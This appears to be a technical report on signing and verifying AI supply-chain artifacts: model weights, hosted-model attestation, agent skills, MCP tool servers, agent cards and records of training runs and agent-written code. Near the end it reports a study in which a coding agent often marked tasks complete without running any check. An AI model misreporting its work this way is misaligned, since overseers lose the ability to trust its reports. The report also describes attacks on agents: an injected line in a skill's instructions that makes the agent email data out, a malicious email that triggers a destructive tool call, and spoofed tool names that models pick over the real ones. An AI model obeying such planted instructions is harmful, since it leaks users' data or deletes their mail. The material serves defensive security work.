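| a container image, run beside the server | the container runtime | yes | before the server starts, by Kyverno or a similar tool |
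| a container image, attached as a disk | Kubernetes | yes | the same, but current tools need extra configuration |
| a container image, unpacked by KServe (under review) | the storage initializer | no | in the storage initializer |
| a bucket or model hub | the storage initializer | no | in the storage initializer |

For the first two, the description has to give the image's digest, since a name or version label can later point to something else.

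Kliukovkin has proposed that the storage initializer verify OMS signatures, or at least compare the download with an expected digest. In strict mode, the server wouldn't start if the check failed. It also wouldn't start if the check couldn't finish, since an attacker who controls the bucket can delete the signature. The policy would also name the expected model and, where possible, its version, so that the attacker couldn't substitute an older model signed by the same company.

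This was still a proposal when Kliukovkin described it. Sigstore already offers a Kubernetes add-on, which Red Hat also distributes, that verifies a model's OMS signature before the server starts. It works on files that are already in place, and administrators must mark each server they want it to check.

### What checking costs

Kliukovkin measured the time from starting a server to its first prediction, using files of 2, 14 and 140 GB. The largest is about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The files were mostly random data packaged with a tiny real model, so the times include delivery but not loading a large model onto GPUs. All the tests ran on one machine in Amazon's cloud with a fairly slow disk.

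For the 140 GB model, the first start took 76 minutes with a container image attached as a disk and 39 minutes with a bucket. The image was slower because the machine wrote it to disk once and then again while unpacking it. On later starts, the server was ready in 12 seconds with the image, which was already on the machine, but took 41 minutes with the bucket because KServe downloaded everything again. Kliukovkin wrote KServe's support for attached images, but has published the test program and raw data. The results suggest that companies that often restart models have a practical reason to choose attached images, which also allow a signature check beforehand.

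For companies that stay with buckets, Kliukovkin measured the cost of hashing separately:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Hashing during the download | less than 0.1% longer | less than 0.1% longer |
| Hashing afterwards | 7% longer | 53% longer |

Most of the extra time for the 140 GB model comes from reading it from disk a second time. One read takes about 18 minutes at the disk's rated speed, and the second pass added 20 minutes. The standard OMS command has to make that pass because it checks files already on disk. The test didn't include verifying the signature itself, but the time that takes doesn't grow with the size of the model.

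With a faster disk, hashing would take up a larger share of the total time. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a CPU needs several minutes to hash 100 GB with SHA-256. The estimate is rough, since another figure in the paper implies about one minute. Kliukovkin's disk would take longer, about 13 minutes, to read the same amount, but a modern GPU server can read its disks many times faster.

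Spoczynski and Melara propose moving the hashing to the GPU. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a system that does this and tested it on models of up to 8.6 GB, which is small by current standards. Hashing the largest model took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The GPU was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3, but only about 30 times faster with SHA-256 on the same card, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The most efficient version used 54 MB of extra GPU memory.

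Hashing on the GPU also shortens the time between the check and the model's use. If the files are checked on disk, another program on the machine could change them before the server reads them. In KServe, if only the server process restarts, the storage initializer doesn't run again, so the server reloads whatever is on the disk. Sentry instead hashes the weights in the GPU memory that the model runs from.

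However, Sentry hashes the tensors in memory instead of the files, so its digests don't match those in an ordinary OMS signature, and the developer would have to sign Sentry's digest as well. The chat template and configuration need a separate check, since Sentry covers only the weights. Sentry's check is also reliable only if the verifying machine can be trusted, which is a reasonable assumption for a company's own server but not for somebody else's.

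### Linking a hosted model to a signed release

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* refers to reports that some providers of hosted models serve slightly different models from those they advertise, often to save on hardware, and says that buyers have no way to check. A signed release doesn't solve this. Calimero Network's *Verification & Measurement* warns its users that release signatures can't show whether a running server loaded the signed files.

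Hardware attestation can provide some of the missing evidence. Some AMD and Intel processors can run a virtual machine whose memory the server's owner can't read or alter. When the machine starts, the processor computes digests of the software it loads, called measurements, and signs them with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. The customer's software can then compare the measurements with those of an approved release.

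The approved measurements must come from a trustworthy source. Apple set a precedent with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. According to the blog post *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Apple publishes every production build, and the user's device decides whether to accept a server. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, publishes its measurements through Sigstore.

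Tinfoil first had to deal with the weights, which a server loads after it has started and the processor has taken its measurements. Tinfoil (2026) describes the solution: the processor measures the expected digest of the weights, together with the code that enforces it. Tinfoil's documentation describes the rest of the chain:

1. A program called Modelwrap downloads the model from an exact Hugging Face commit and packs it into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, so one 32-byte root covers every file.
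2. Tinfoil writes the root into a configuration file, together with the versions of the server software, and puts the file in a public GitHub repository.
3. A GitHub workflow calculates the measurements that a processor should report for this configuration. It signs them with a keyless certificate and records the signature in Sigstore's log.
4. When the server starts, the processor measures its firmware, operating-system kernel and start-up options. The options include the configuration file's digest, which the server compares with the file on disk. The server also checks an attestation from each NVIDIA GPU, and stops if one fails.
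5. As the server reads the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks every block against the root. If a block has changed, the read fails.
6. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software verifies the processor's report and the Sigstore bundle, and compares the measurements in the two. It also checks that the connection uses the encryption key listed in the report, so that the prompt can't go to a different machine.

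The formats are the same as those package publishers use. In Tinfoil's demonstration on Amazon's hardware, Cosign verifies an attestation in a DSSE envelope, and the attestation's predicate contains the measurements the hardware should report.

Tinfoil considered checking a signature on the model files instead, but the owner of the physical machine could change the disk after the check. dm-verity checks each block as the server reads it. This makes loading from a fast disk about 80% slower. Hashing added almost no time in Kliukovkin's test, probably because the disk there was slow and the processor was often idle. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

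The method also works for secret weights. A company can publish the root without the model, and customers can then confirm that they get the same model each time, although they can't tell what it is.

Confident Security, another hosting company, has its customers' software make a similar identity check. The example code for OpenPCC's client library accepts release evidence only from GitHub workflows in one of the company's repositories. The example's pattern allows any workflow file on any branch, so it wouldn't stop an attack like the one on Red Hat's packages, which used a fake workflow on a temporary branch. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a research prototype with almost the same name, which served a Llama 3 model on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Its own checks added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time per request, not counting the secure hardware's overhead.

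### What the customer still has to trust

The customer depends on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA to have built secure chips. Tinfoil assumes that nobody can extract the keys from a processor. An attacker who extracted them could sign a false report, and the customer's software would accept it. Attacks on this kind of hardware exist, so the assumption may not always hold.

The customer also has to trust the software that the measurements identify. An article in ACM Queue points out that attestation shows which code is running, but users must still decide whether to trust that code. Tinfoil publishes its code and makes its server image reproducible, so an auditor can rebuild the image and compare the measurements. Without such an audit, customers rely on the GitHub workflow. An intruder who took over that workflow, as happened at TanStack, could use it to sign the measurements of a malicious server.

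The chain that Tinfoil describes does not include the developer's own signature. Modelwrap compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums, so if somebody replaced the model on Hugging Face before Tinfoil downloaded it, every later check would still pass. For a public model, a customer can check for this by downloading the same commit, verifying the developer's OMS signature if there is one, and running Modelwrap to see whether it produces the same root.

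Tinfoil can also change the model behind a name. Customers connect to the model's server through a router, which runs on the same kind of protected machine. Their software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's server. The router's code fixes which GitHub repository belongs to each model, but the router accepts the latest release from that repository. If Tinfoil published a release with more heavily quantized weights, the router would accept it without a change to its code. Customers could discover the change by checking, because the release would be public and the router lists the releases it is currently using.

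Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets customers require an exact release. It applies to the machine the customer connects to. For the hosted models, that machine is the router, so the feature doesn't appear to prevent a change in the model weights behind the router.

A display on the provider's website can't replace these checks. Cohere shows a green shield beside models that run on attested hardware, but warns that the shield doesn't prove what handled a particular request, because it isn't linked to the customer's connection.

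Even after a proper check, the customer has little evidence to show anyone else. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet specification, proposes a signed receipt for each response, containing the model's identity, digests of the prompt and response, and a reference to the hardware's report. A company could keep these receipts as evidence of which model produced a disputed answer, but an auditor would still have to verify the hardware report before relying on them.

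## Signed agent skills, tool servers and agent cards

In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. ClawHub is the community marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messages. A skill is a directory of instructions, scripts and reference files that the agent loads for a task. Koi linked 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones (about 8%). Unit 42, a security research group, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which examined a different set of skills in the first weeks and judged about 17% of them malicious.

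The campaign's skills looked professional, with names suggesting cryptocurrency tools or YouTube summaries. Their documentation listed a fake tool as a prerequisite. To install it, Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside, and Mac users had to paste a script into the terminal. Both methods installed malware that stole passwords and other credentials. The attack relied on users following these instructions and didn't require a flaw in OpenClaw. Of the other six skills, three used a similar fake tool, two hid a backdoor deep in working code, and one posed as a weather tool while stealing the agent's stored credentials.

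An agent can also follow harmful instructions in a skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, which it reads and acts on with its own access to files, programs and logged-in accounts. Suppose the company behind Earshot publishes a skill that tells an agent to transcribe a recording and save the text in the user's folder. If an attacker adds "then email a copy to this address", the agent may send the email even though no code has changed. The instructions therefore need the same protection as the skill's scripts.

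Agents also depend on MCP servers, programs that provide tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, and on agent cards, which other agents publish to list their identity, address and abilities. Developers have begun to sign skills, MCP servers and agent cards.

Signatures alone would have done little against the ClawHub campaign, because the attackers could have signed their own skills. A signature would have covered the link in the documentation but not the malware it led to, which the attackers could have replaced at any time. Signatures would have helped more against the 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line program, because a user who expected ClawHub's signature would have noticed the wrong signer.

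OpenClaw responded by scanning skills. ClawHub now packs each skill into an archive, computes its SHA-256 digest and looks up the digest at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If VirusTotal hasn't analysed the archive, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model examines the instructions and scripts. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw admits that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match any known virus. The language model may recognise some of them, but a daily scan could still miss a change to a file that the skill links to but doesn't contain.

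### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA signs its agent skills with OMS, the format it uses for models, so one signature covers `SKILL.md`, the scripts, the reference files and everything else in the directory. NVIDIA stores the signature in a separate file, `skill.oms.sig`, and signs with a key certified by its own certificate authority.

The user verifies the skill with the `model-signing` program and NVIDIA's certificate. The check fails if anyone has changed a word of the instructions or added a file. Verification is a separate command, so it protects an agent only if the user or an installation script runs it and rejects the skill when the check fails.

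In NVIDIA's procedure, the publisher scans the complete skill directory, fixes or accepts each finding, fills in a description called a skill card, and then signs exactly what it will release. A signed skill can therefore have known problems that the publisher accepted, so NVIDIA tells users to read the card and the scan report too.

Many users will want to adapt a skill's instructions to their own work. NVIDIA recommends verifying a skill again after any local change, but the check will fail because the edited file no longer matches the signature. A company that edits a skill should review the result and sign it as its own version, as CoSAI advises for modified models.

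### Checking a tool server before it starts

MCP servers are ordinary programs, so developers can sign them with the tools they already use for packages and containers. Many users start a server with one command that downloads and runs a package from npm or PyPI. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* warns that this can give a stranger's code access to the user's source code and passwords.

Stacklok's program ToolHive runs each server in a container with limited permissions. Before starting a server from its built-in registry, ToolHive finds the signatures and attestations for the container image's digest, verifies them through Sigstore and compares the provenance with the values in the registry. For GitHub's own MCP server, the entry requires:

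| Field | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Repository | `github/github-mcp-server` |
| Workflow | `docker-publish.yml` |
| Machine | hosted by GitHub |
| Identity provider | GitHub's token service for workflows |

The server's developers sign through their CI workflow, Stacklok supplies the expected values, and ToolHive checks the signature against them on the user's machine. Users don't have to find out which signer to expect, often the hardest part of verification, though they must trust Stacklok's registry.

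The mode determines what happens after a failed check. The strict mode, which Stacklok recommends for production, prevents the server from starting. The default mode prints a warning and starts the server anyway, and a third mode skips the check. Stacklok made the warning mode the default to ease migration, but a user who overlooks the warning runs the unverified server.

The entry for GitHub's server also doesn't specify a branch or tag. If ToolHive accepts any branch, an intruder who can create a branch in the repository could use an altered copy of the workflow to build a malicious image, much as the attacker did with Red Hat's npm packages in June. Checking the branch would not catch an attack like the one on TanStack.

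ToolHive's documentation, also from Stacklok, lists provenance among the data for servers that come as containers. Other servers run on their provider's machines, so the user gets only an address and has no image to verify. Customers of hosted models face the same problem.

### What the official MCP registry requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched a preview of its official server registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the registry was still in preview in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores descriptions that point to packages on npm, PyPI and other services, mainly for use by marketplaces that add their own ratings and checks. It doesn't store the servers' code.

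The registry controls who can publish under which name. Only the owner of the GitHub account `alice` can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, and names beginning `com.example` require control of the domain example.com. It then checks that the package belongs with the name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* gives a different rule for each kind of package:

| Package | What must match or be present |
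|---|---|
| npm | the server's name in a field of the package's `package.json` file |
| PyPI and NuGet | the server's name in the README, possibly inside a hidden comment |
| Container image | the server's name in a label on the image |
| MCPB, a bundle format for MCP servers | "mcp" in the download address, and a SHA-256 digest in the registry entry |

None of these rules requires a signature or provenance. Only someone who can publish a package can add the matching name to it, so a stranger can't list somebody else's package. The matching name doesn't show which source code the package came from. For MCPB bundles, the user's software compares the digest with the file before installation, but the registry doesn't.

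The registry doesn't require a digest for container images, so an entry may identify an image by a version tag such as `1.0.0`, which can be moved to a different image. The registry also leaves malware scanning to the package registries and marketplaces.

The protocol itself doesn't require signing. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists stricter authorization and a formal system for extensions among the main changes, but not the signing of servers or tools. Authorization controls whether a user may access a server, but doesn't establish whether the user's agent should trust it. In November the same maintainers announced a schedule of two specification releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*), so a signing requirement would have to wait for one of those.

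### Signed agent cards

Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to pass tasks to one another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets them work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, so the calling agent relies on the other agent's card. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, someone who alters the card could send the caller to a different machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent doesn't have.

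In version 1.0 of A2A, signing an agent card is optional, but clients should verify any signature they find, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains. In AG2's software, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately.

An agent card's signature uses JWS and depends on canonicalization, which DSSE was designed to avoid. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifier finds the public key using the key identifier and the web address of a key set, both given in the signature. An attacker can sign a false card with their own key and put their own address in the signature. The client therefore needs its own list of acceptable signers or key addresses, which the protocol leaves to whoever runs the client.

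An attacker can also alter a card and delete its signature. A client that rejects bad signatures but accepts unsigned cards will accept the altered card, which violates in-toto's monotonic principle.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a prototype that adds a Sigstore signature to an agent card. Red Hat's Rossoctl software manages agents on Kubernetes and already checks the identity of each running agent. But an intruder could replace the card in storage before Rossoctl reads it, and the running agent would still pass the identity check.

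In the prototype, the CI workflow that builds the agent also signs its card with a keyless certificate and adds provenance that records the repository and commit. The workflow combines the card, signature and provenance into one document, which the cluster stores as configuration data. When Rossoctl reads the document, it verifies the signature, checks that the signer matches the expected repository and workflow, and confirms that Rekor recorded the signing. The administrator can see the verification result for every card.

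Rossoctl has an audit mode that reports failures without blocking anything, so teams can find signing mistakes before they affect running agents. With audit mode off, a card whose signature fails verification never becomes active. Rossoctl still accepts unsigned cards because Red Hat wants older cards to keep working until their developers start signing.

That exception undermines the protection. In Red Hat's example, the attacker can alter the card in the cluster's configuration data, and that person could also delete the signature. Administrators would see that the card has no provenance, but Rossoctl would still activate it. A sensible next step would be to let administrators require signatures for each agent whose workflow already produces them.

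The signature also covers only the card, not the agent's program. Red Hat plans to use an experimental feature of SPIRE, the identity system Rossoctl uses, that denies an identity to any agent running from an unsigned container image. Neither check shows that the agent has the capabilities listed on its card, a problem Red Hat is working on separately.

### Two tools with the same name

An agent can connect to several MCP servers at once, and MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server. If Earshot's server offers a tool called `transcribe`, a stranger's server can offer one with the same name. The language model chooses between them based on their names, descriptions and input formats, all of which the stranger can copy.

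Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models choose the wrong provider. They connected an agent to two servers. The legitimate server's one tool fetched and stored a dataset, and the attacker's server offered a competing tool. The attacker's tool had either the same name or an unrelated one, and its input format either suited the task or didn't. Its description was unrelated, copied from the legitimate tool, or copied with added claims of official approval. They ran each of the 12 combinations 50 times on each of five models.

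These are the results for five of the combinations. The first figure is how often the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is how often it asked the user or declined to choose:

| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Same name and description, unsuitable format | 0% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
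| Same name and description, suitable format | 6% / 94% | 100% / 0% | 84% / 16% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Same name, claims of approval, suitable format | 26% / 74% | 100% / 0% | 70% / 30% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Different name, claims of approval, suitable format | 0% / 22% | 50% / 0% | 42% / 56% | 4% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

A matching name alone did almost no harm. When the description and input format also matched, three of the five models chose the attacker's tool every time. They did so even for the half of the test prompts that stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

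When the attacker copies a tool's name and description, the model has almost no information to tell the two tools apart, but a random choice would be wrong only half the time. Three models always chose the attacker's tool, perhaps partly because of the order in which the agent listed the tools, which the paper doesn't report varying. The 100% figures therefore show that the models can't identify the provider, but they may not predict how often a real attack would succeed. The last row is more worrying because the attacker's tool was still chosen some of the time despite having a different name. Any attacker can write "officially verified" in a description, and the model has no signature to check the claim against.

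The result held when Anbiaee and colleagues tried five unrelated names and five versions of the approval claims. Adding more of the attacker's tools had mixed effects. When the name and format matched but the description didn't, increasing the number from one to ten raised Qwen's error rate from 40% to 100% and lowered DeepSeek's from 28% to zero. All the tests used a single task, and other tools or agents may give different rates.

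Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use. That is safer than guessing, but the user may not know either. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying each tool to a verified provider, for example with a signed list of the server's tools. The agent's software has to enforce this link, because an attacker can sign a list too. The software could let the user choose the provider in advance and hide competing tools from the model.

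### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a check of this kind before an agent uses a server. Metere's company, Enclawed, already ships it in its agent software. The server publishes a short signed document at a standard web address. The document lists the server's identity, its publisher and its clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data it may handle. A hospital could use the clearance to keep patient records away from a server approved only for internal notices.

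The agent's software, which Metere calls the host, makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document is for an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signing key is on the host's list of trusted keys and hasn't expired.
3. The host allows that key to vouch for the stated clearance.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The clearance is high enough for the data.
6. If the document lists the server's permitted addresses, the current address is among them.

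The strict version of Enclawed's software refuses a server that fails verification, while the open version warns and lets the host decide. Both record the decision in a log where later changes can be detected.

Even after a server passes these checks, the host allows only the tools that the operator has listed for that server, whatever else the server offers or the model calls. In Enclawed's example, which uses Google's Gmail server, the agent may search threads and create drafts. If a malicious email causes the model to call a tool that deletes everything, the host blocks the call before sending anything to Google.

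In that example, all the protection comes from the permitted list. Google doesn't publish the signed document, so Enclawed relies on a locally signed extension that contains Google's address and the list. Most users would be in the same position until server operators publish such documents.

Enclawed's 48 automated tests all passed. Metere also had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names designed to slip past the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all. These refusals add little evidence, because the host accepts only exact matches with the list and the model had no trusted key to sign its forgeries. The smaller set of adversarial tests was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied documents to server addresses.

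The proposal would stop the attack that Anbiaee and colleagues tested if the operator hadn't admitted the attacker's server. If the operator had admitted both servers and permitted the same tool name on each, the host would still need a rule for choosing between them.

The signed document also contains no digest of the server's software or of its tools' definitions, so an admitted server can change what a permitted tool does without invalidating the signature. Metere leaves detecting such changes to separate monitoring software. The document has no expiry date of its own, and the host can't look up whether the publisher has withdrawn it.

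Metere wants MCP to adopt the format so that one document works with every agent. The paper describes submitting the format to MCP's maintainers as a future step, although its acknowledgements cite a companion proposal, number 2809, in MCP's repository. The format requires no changes to existing MCP messages, so it could be an optional extension.

### Limiting what a signed tool can do

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a validly signed tool can do its advertised job and still leak a user's data. A tool should therefore get only the access it needs, however trustworthy its signer.

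Permissions limit what a program can do. ToolHive's registry lists permissions alongside provenance, so even a container from a known developer can't use the whole machine. An Earshot transcription tool, for example, could be limited to one folder of recordings and one server. Permitted-tool lists like Metere's also prevent damage other than leaks, such as deleted email. But permissions usually apply to a whole program. If a tool handles both public and confidential recordings, a rule that lets it contact a server doesn't determine which recordings it may send there.

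Aun and colleagues propose isolating the data as well. For each call, their system starts fresh copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data its destination may see, and the system discards the copies after the call. Hidden code can still run, but it can't reveal a confidential recording that its copy never received.

Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs with this system, but detected it in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs with the alternatives they tested. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which would be barely noticeable beside the time a language model takes to respond. The protection depends on whether the operator labels data correctly and the copies are properly confined. It doesn't stop a tool from sending a harmful command to a server it is allowed to use.

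When the system detects that a tool's requests depend on data the destination shouldn't see, it can still use the signature to tie saved evidence to the exact release. An outside investigator can then rerun that release and confirm the leak, provided the tool behaves the same way each time.

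## Proposals to sign records of training runs and of code written by AI agents

An OMS signature can show that the company behind Earshot released a set of weights, but not which recordings it used for training. The Python package's provenance identifies a commit but doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent wrote its code. Several projects aim to fill these gaps with more signed records. A signature makes later changes to a record detectable but doesn't show that the record was accurate in the first place, and the projects differ mainly in how they address this problem.

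### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, designed a system for companies that rent machines from a training provider they don't fully trust. Atlas covers four stages: data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. Software on the provider's machines records each stage. Suppose the Earshot company adapts an existing speech model to medical dictation. The training stage would go like this:

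1. The recording software computes a digest of every input, such as the recordings and the base model, and checks the signed record of how each input was made.
2. The training program runs in a protected virtual machine, and the processor measures the software there.
3. When training ends, the recording software lists the digests of the inputs and of the new weights, together with the training settings and the processor's report.
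4. It adds the digest of each input's record, which links the stages into a chain.
5. It signs the result with a key generated inside the protected hardware and sends it to a transparency log.

A hospital that wants to buy the model can check this chain without the recordings. Its software verifies the signatures, compares the digests with the expected ones, examines the processor's reports and follows the chain back as far as the hospital's policy requires. These checks would reveal whether the provider had trained on a different dataset from the one in the data-processing record or had skipped the evaluation, but not whether the recordings were accurate or the patients had agreed to their use.

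The key belongs to the protected hardware, so the provider can't simply write a record of a training run that never happened. But the record starts only when the data enters the system. If somebody had poisoned the recordings before then, Atlas would still compute their digest and the chain would verify.

Atlas is a research prototype that Spoczynski and colleagues built on Rekor and Intel's protected virtual machines. They used it while fine-tuning a BERT text model and a search-ranking model, and training took less than 8% longer in preliminary tests. They argue that the design is secure but did not test it against real attacks. They also acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs was poor, though GPU attestation has since become practical for hosted models, as Tinfoil's servers show. They leave training across several machines, which large training runs require, to future work.

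Intel Labs also publishes a command-line tool, *Atlas CLI*, which it warns is unstable and not for production. The tool can establish less than the system in the paper. In *Atlas CLI Examples*, the user creates one record for a dataset and another for a model, then links them with a third command. The tool doesn't observe the training, so a user can link the wrong dataset by mistake or on purpose. Hardware attestation is optional. According to the *Atlas CLI User Guide*, checking a record against Rekor confirms only its digest and signature.

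### A chain from training data to each answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for five stages: the training data, the weights, quantization (if any), deployment and each answer the model gives. Every record includes the digest of the one before it. Sharif submitted the text to the IETF as an individual, so it is a proposal, not a standard. This version was due to expire in October 2026.

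The provider computes a digest of every training document, builds a Merkle tree over the digests as Rekor does with log entries, and signs the root. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, a proof that one document is in the tree needs at most 24 digests, or 768 bytes. A newspaper could use such a proof to confirm that the corpus contained a particular article, without seeing the other documents.

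However, the newspaper needs the provider's cooperation, because only the provider can produce the proof. Showing that an article is absent is harder, because the provider would have to hand over all 15 million digests, about 480 MB, and the check would still miss a copy of the article with one extra space. The provider could also leave documents out of the tree before signing it. The weights record refers to the training-data record, but nothing in the chain shows that the training program read those documents and no others. Sharif asks for hardware attestation only at deployment, whereas Atlas uses it during training.

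The training-data record also has fields for licences and poisoned documents. In the example, all the data is listed as licensed and no documents as flagged by screening. Sharif lists false claims about training data as a threat, but the provider fills in these fields itself, so the signature shows only that the provider made the claim. The draft also cites research finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size. In the example's corpus, 250 documents would be one in 60,000, and a screening program could easily miss them.

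| | Atlas | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stages recorded | data processing, training, evaluation, deployment | training data, weights, quantization, deployment, each answer |
| Signer | software at the training provider, with a key from protected hardware | mainly the model provider, with its own keys |
| What a verifier can check without the training data | signatures, digests, hardware reports, order of the stages | signatures, links between records, presence of a given document |
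| Status | prototype | proposal |

The draft also has no record for fine-tuning or evaluation. It recommends rejecting quantized files whose rounding errors exceed a limit, but such a limit would probably miss a small targeted change, as Liu and Tsai's statistical checks did. Each record contains its own signature, which covers "the attestation content", but Sharif doesn't define exactly which bytes that means, whereas DSSE does define the bytes to be signed.

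### Several records for one model

The model-signing project's developers have discussed how to keep a model's signature, provenance and bill of materials together as it moves between hubs. In the project's issue tracker, ralphbean compares two layouts:

```
Separate files                One combined file

model.sig                     model.sigstore.jsonl
model.slsa.sigstore.json        line 1: OMS signature
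model.spdx.sigstore.json        line 2: provenance
                                line 3: bill of materials
```

ralphbean recommends the combined file, to which hubs and companies can append their own records. The model's signature can't cover this file, because it keeps changing. ralphbean says that separate files avoid this problem. But OMS verification by default rejects files added after signing, so a new provenance file could make a genuine model look altered.

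The code change *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (ralphbean, 2025) would make the library skip attestation files by default. Its list of names to skip includes `claims.jsonl` but not `model.sigstore.jsonl`, the name ralphbean recommends. In April 2026 the developers put the change on hold until Maruseac could propose a general rule for exclusions. Publishers can already sign all three records, but at that point the project hadn't agreed on where to put them.

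### Agentic process evidence

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record of how an AI agent produced a change. Both work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing packages. They point out that a company can question a human developer about a change months later, but can't question an agent after its session ends. The commit doesn't show which model or tools the agent used.

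Under their proposal, a session log records the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with its result. When the change is finished, software outside the agent's control signs an in-toto statement. The subject is the commit, and the predicate cites each session log by its digest. These are the predicate's fields:

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `processType` | yes | kind of work, such as writing or reviewing code |
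| `providers` | yes | the program that ran the agent, the agent and its models |
| `result` | yes | how the work ended |
| `owner` | yes | the accountable person or team |
| `startTimestamp`, `endTimestamp` | yes | when the work began and ended |
| `sessionsLogs` | for code changes | location and digest of each log |
| `reviewers` | when a person works with the agent | who reviewed the work |
| `tools` | no | tools the agent used |
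| `contextArtifacts` | no | policies and guidelines the agent received |
| `traceId`, `intents`, `processSummary` | no | an identifier for the whole process, its aims and a summary |
| `custom` | no | other details, such as the task and the starting commit |

Here is a predicate for a fix to Earshot that an agent wrote and a person reviewed. The details are fictional, and the digests are cut short:

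```json
{
  "processType": "code-development",
  "providers": [{
    "harness": {"name": "example-editor", "version": "4.2"},
    "agent": {"id": "coder-1", "name": "example-agent"},
    "languageModels": [{
      "inferenceProvider": "example/large",
      "resolved": "example/large-20261001"
    }]
  }],
  "sessionsLogs": [{
    "uri": "https://logs.example/earshot/5e21.json",
    "digest": {"sha256": "4b7d90..."}
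  }],
  "tools": [{"name": "Read"}, {"name": "Write"}],
  "contextArtifacts": [{
    "tags": ["policy"],
    "uri": "https://example.com/coding-rules.md",
    "digest": {"sha256": "e803c1..."}
  }],
  "custom": {
    "baseCommit": {"digest": {"gitCommit": "3d81f0..."}},
    "requirements": [{
      "issue": "https://github.com/example/earshot/issues/212",
      "title": "Handle silent recordings"
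    }]
  },
  "result": "COMPLETED",
  "owner": "mina@example.com",
  "reviewers": ["tomas@example.com"],
  "startTimestamp": "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z",
  "endTimestamp": "2026-11-03T10:02:00Z"
}
```

The company could check this record automatically before merging or releasing the fix. Its policy might require an approved model, a copy of the coding rules among the agent's inputs, and a reviewer other than the owner. The model entry lists both the model the user requested and the one that answered, in case they differ. A language model can read the logs and issue a signed verdict on rules that software can't check by comparing fields, such as a requirement that the agent keep to its task. That verdict has the same predicate type as the original record, so the policy must also check `processType` to tell them apart.

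The `reviewers` field is weak evidence of review because the signing software enters the name and the reviewer doesn't sign. In Kainan and Hershman's example, the named reviewer is the developer who ran the agent, and the software creates the statement 18 seconds after the commit, before anyone has reviewed the change for merging. They recommend recording the commit that reaches the main branch instead, which would leave time for a second person to review the change.

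A JFrog product feature already provides better evidence of review. According to JFrog's *GitHub Integration for PR Merge Evidence*, it takes merge and approval details from GitHub and attaches them to a release as signed evidence. The record of approval then comes from the service where the reviewer approved the code, although it doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read it.

Agentic process evidence is only a proposal. Kainan and Hershman provide a specification and example files, but no evaluation or report of the system in use. They acknowledge that the signature identifies the signer and protects the record from changes but doesn't show that the record is complete or true. If an agent worked on a change in three sessions and the logging software recorded only two, the signed record would still look complete.

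### When the signed record is wrong

An accurate log can still contain a claim that nobody checked. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with GitHub Copilot's coding agent. The agent marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files. In 186 cases (57.8%), it ran no check between editing the files and marking the task complete. The study defined checks broadly, including running the changed program or opening a web page, and less than 5% of the checks were formal tests.

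They also estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent changed code ended without a check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1–35.7%). The developer may have tested some changes by hand, which the logs wouldn't record, and the rate may differ for other developers or agents. But `"result": "COMPLETED"` shouldn't count as evidence that the code works.

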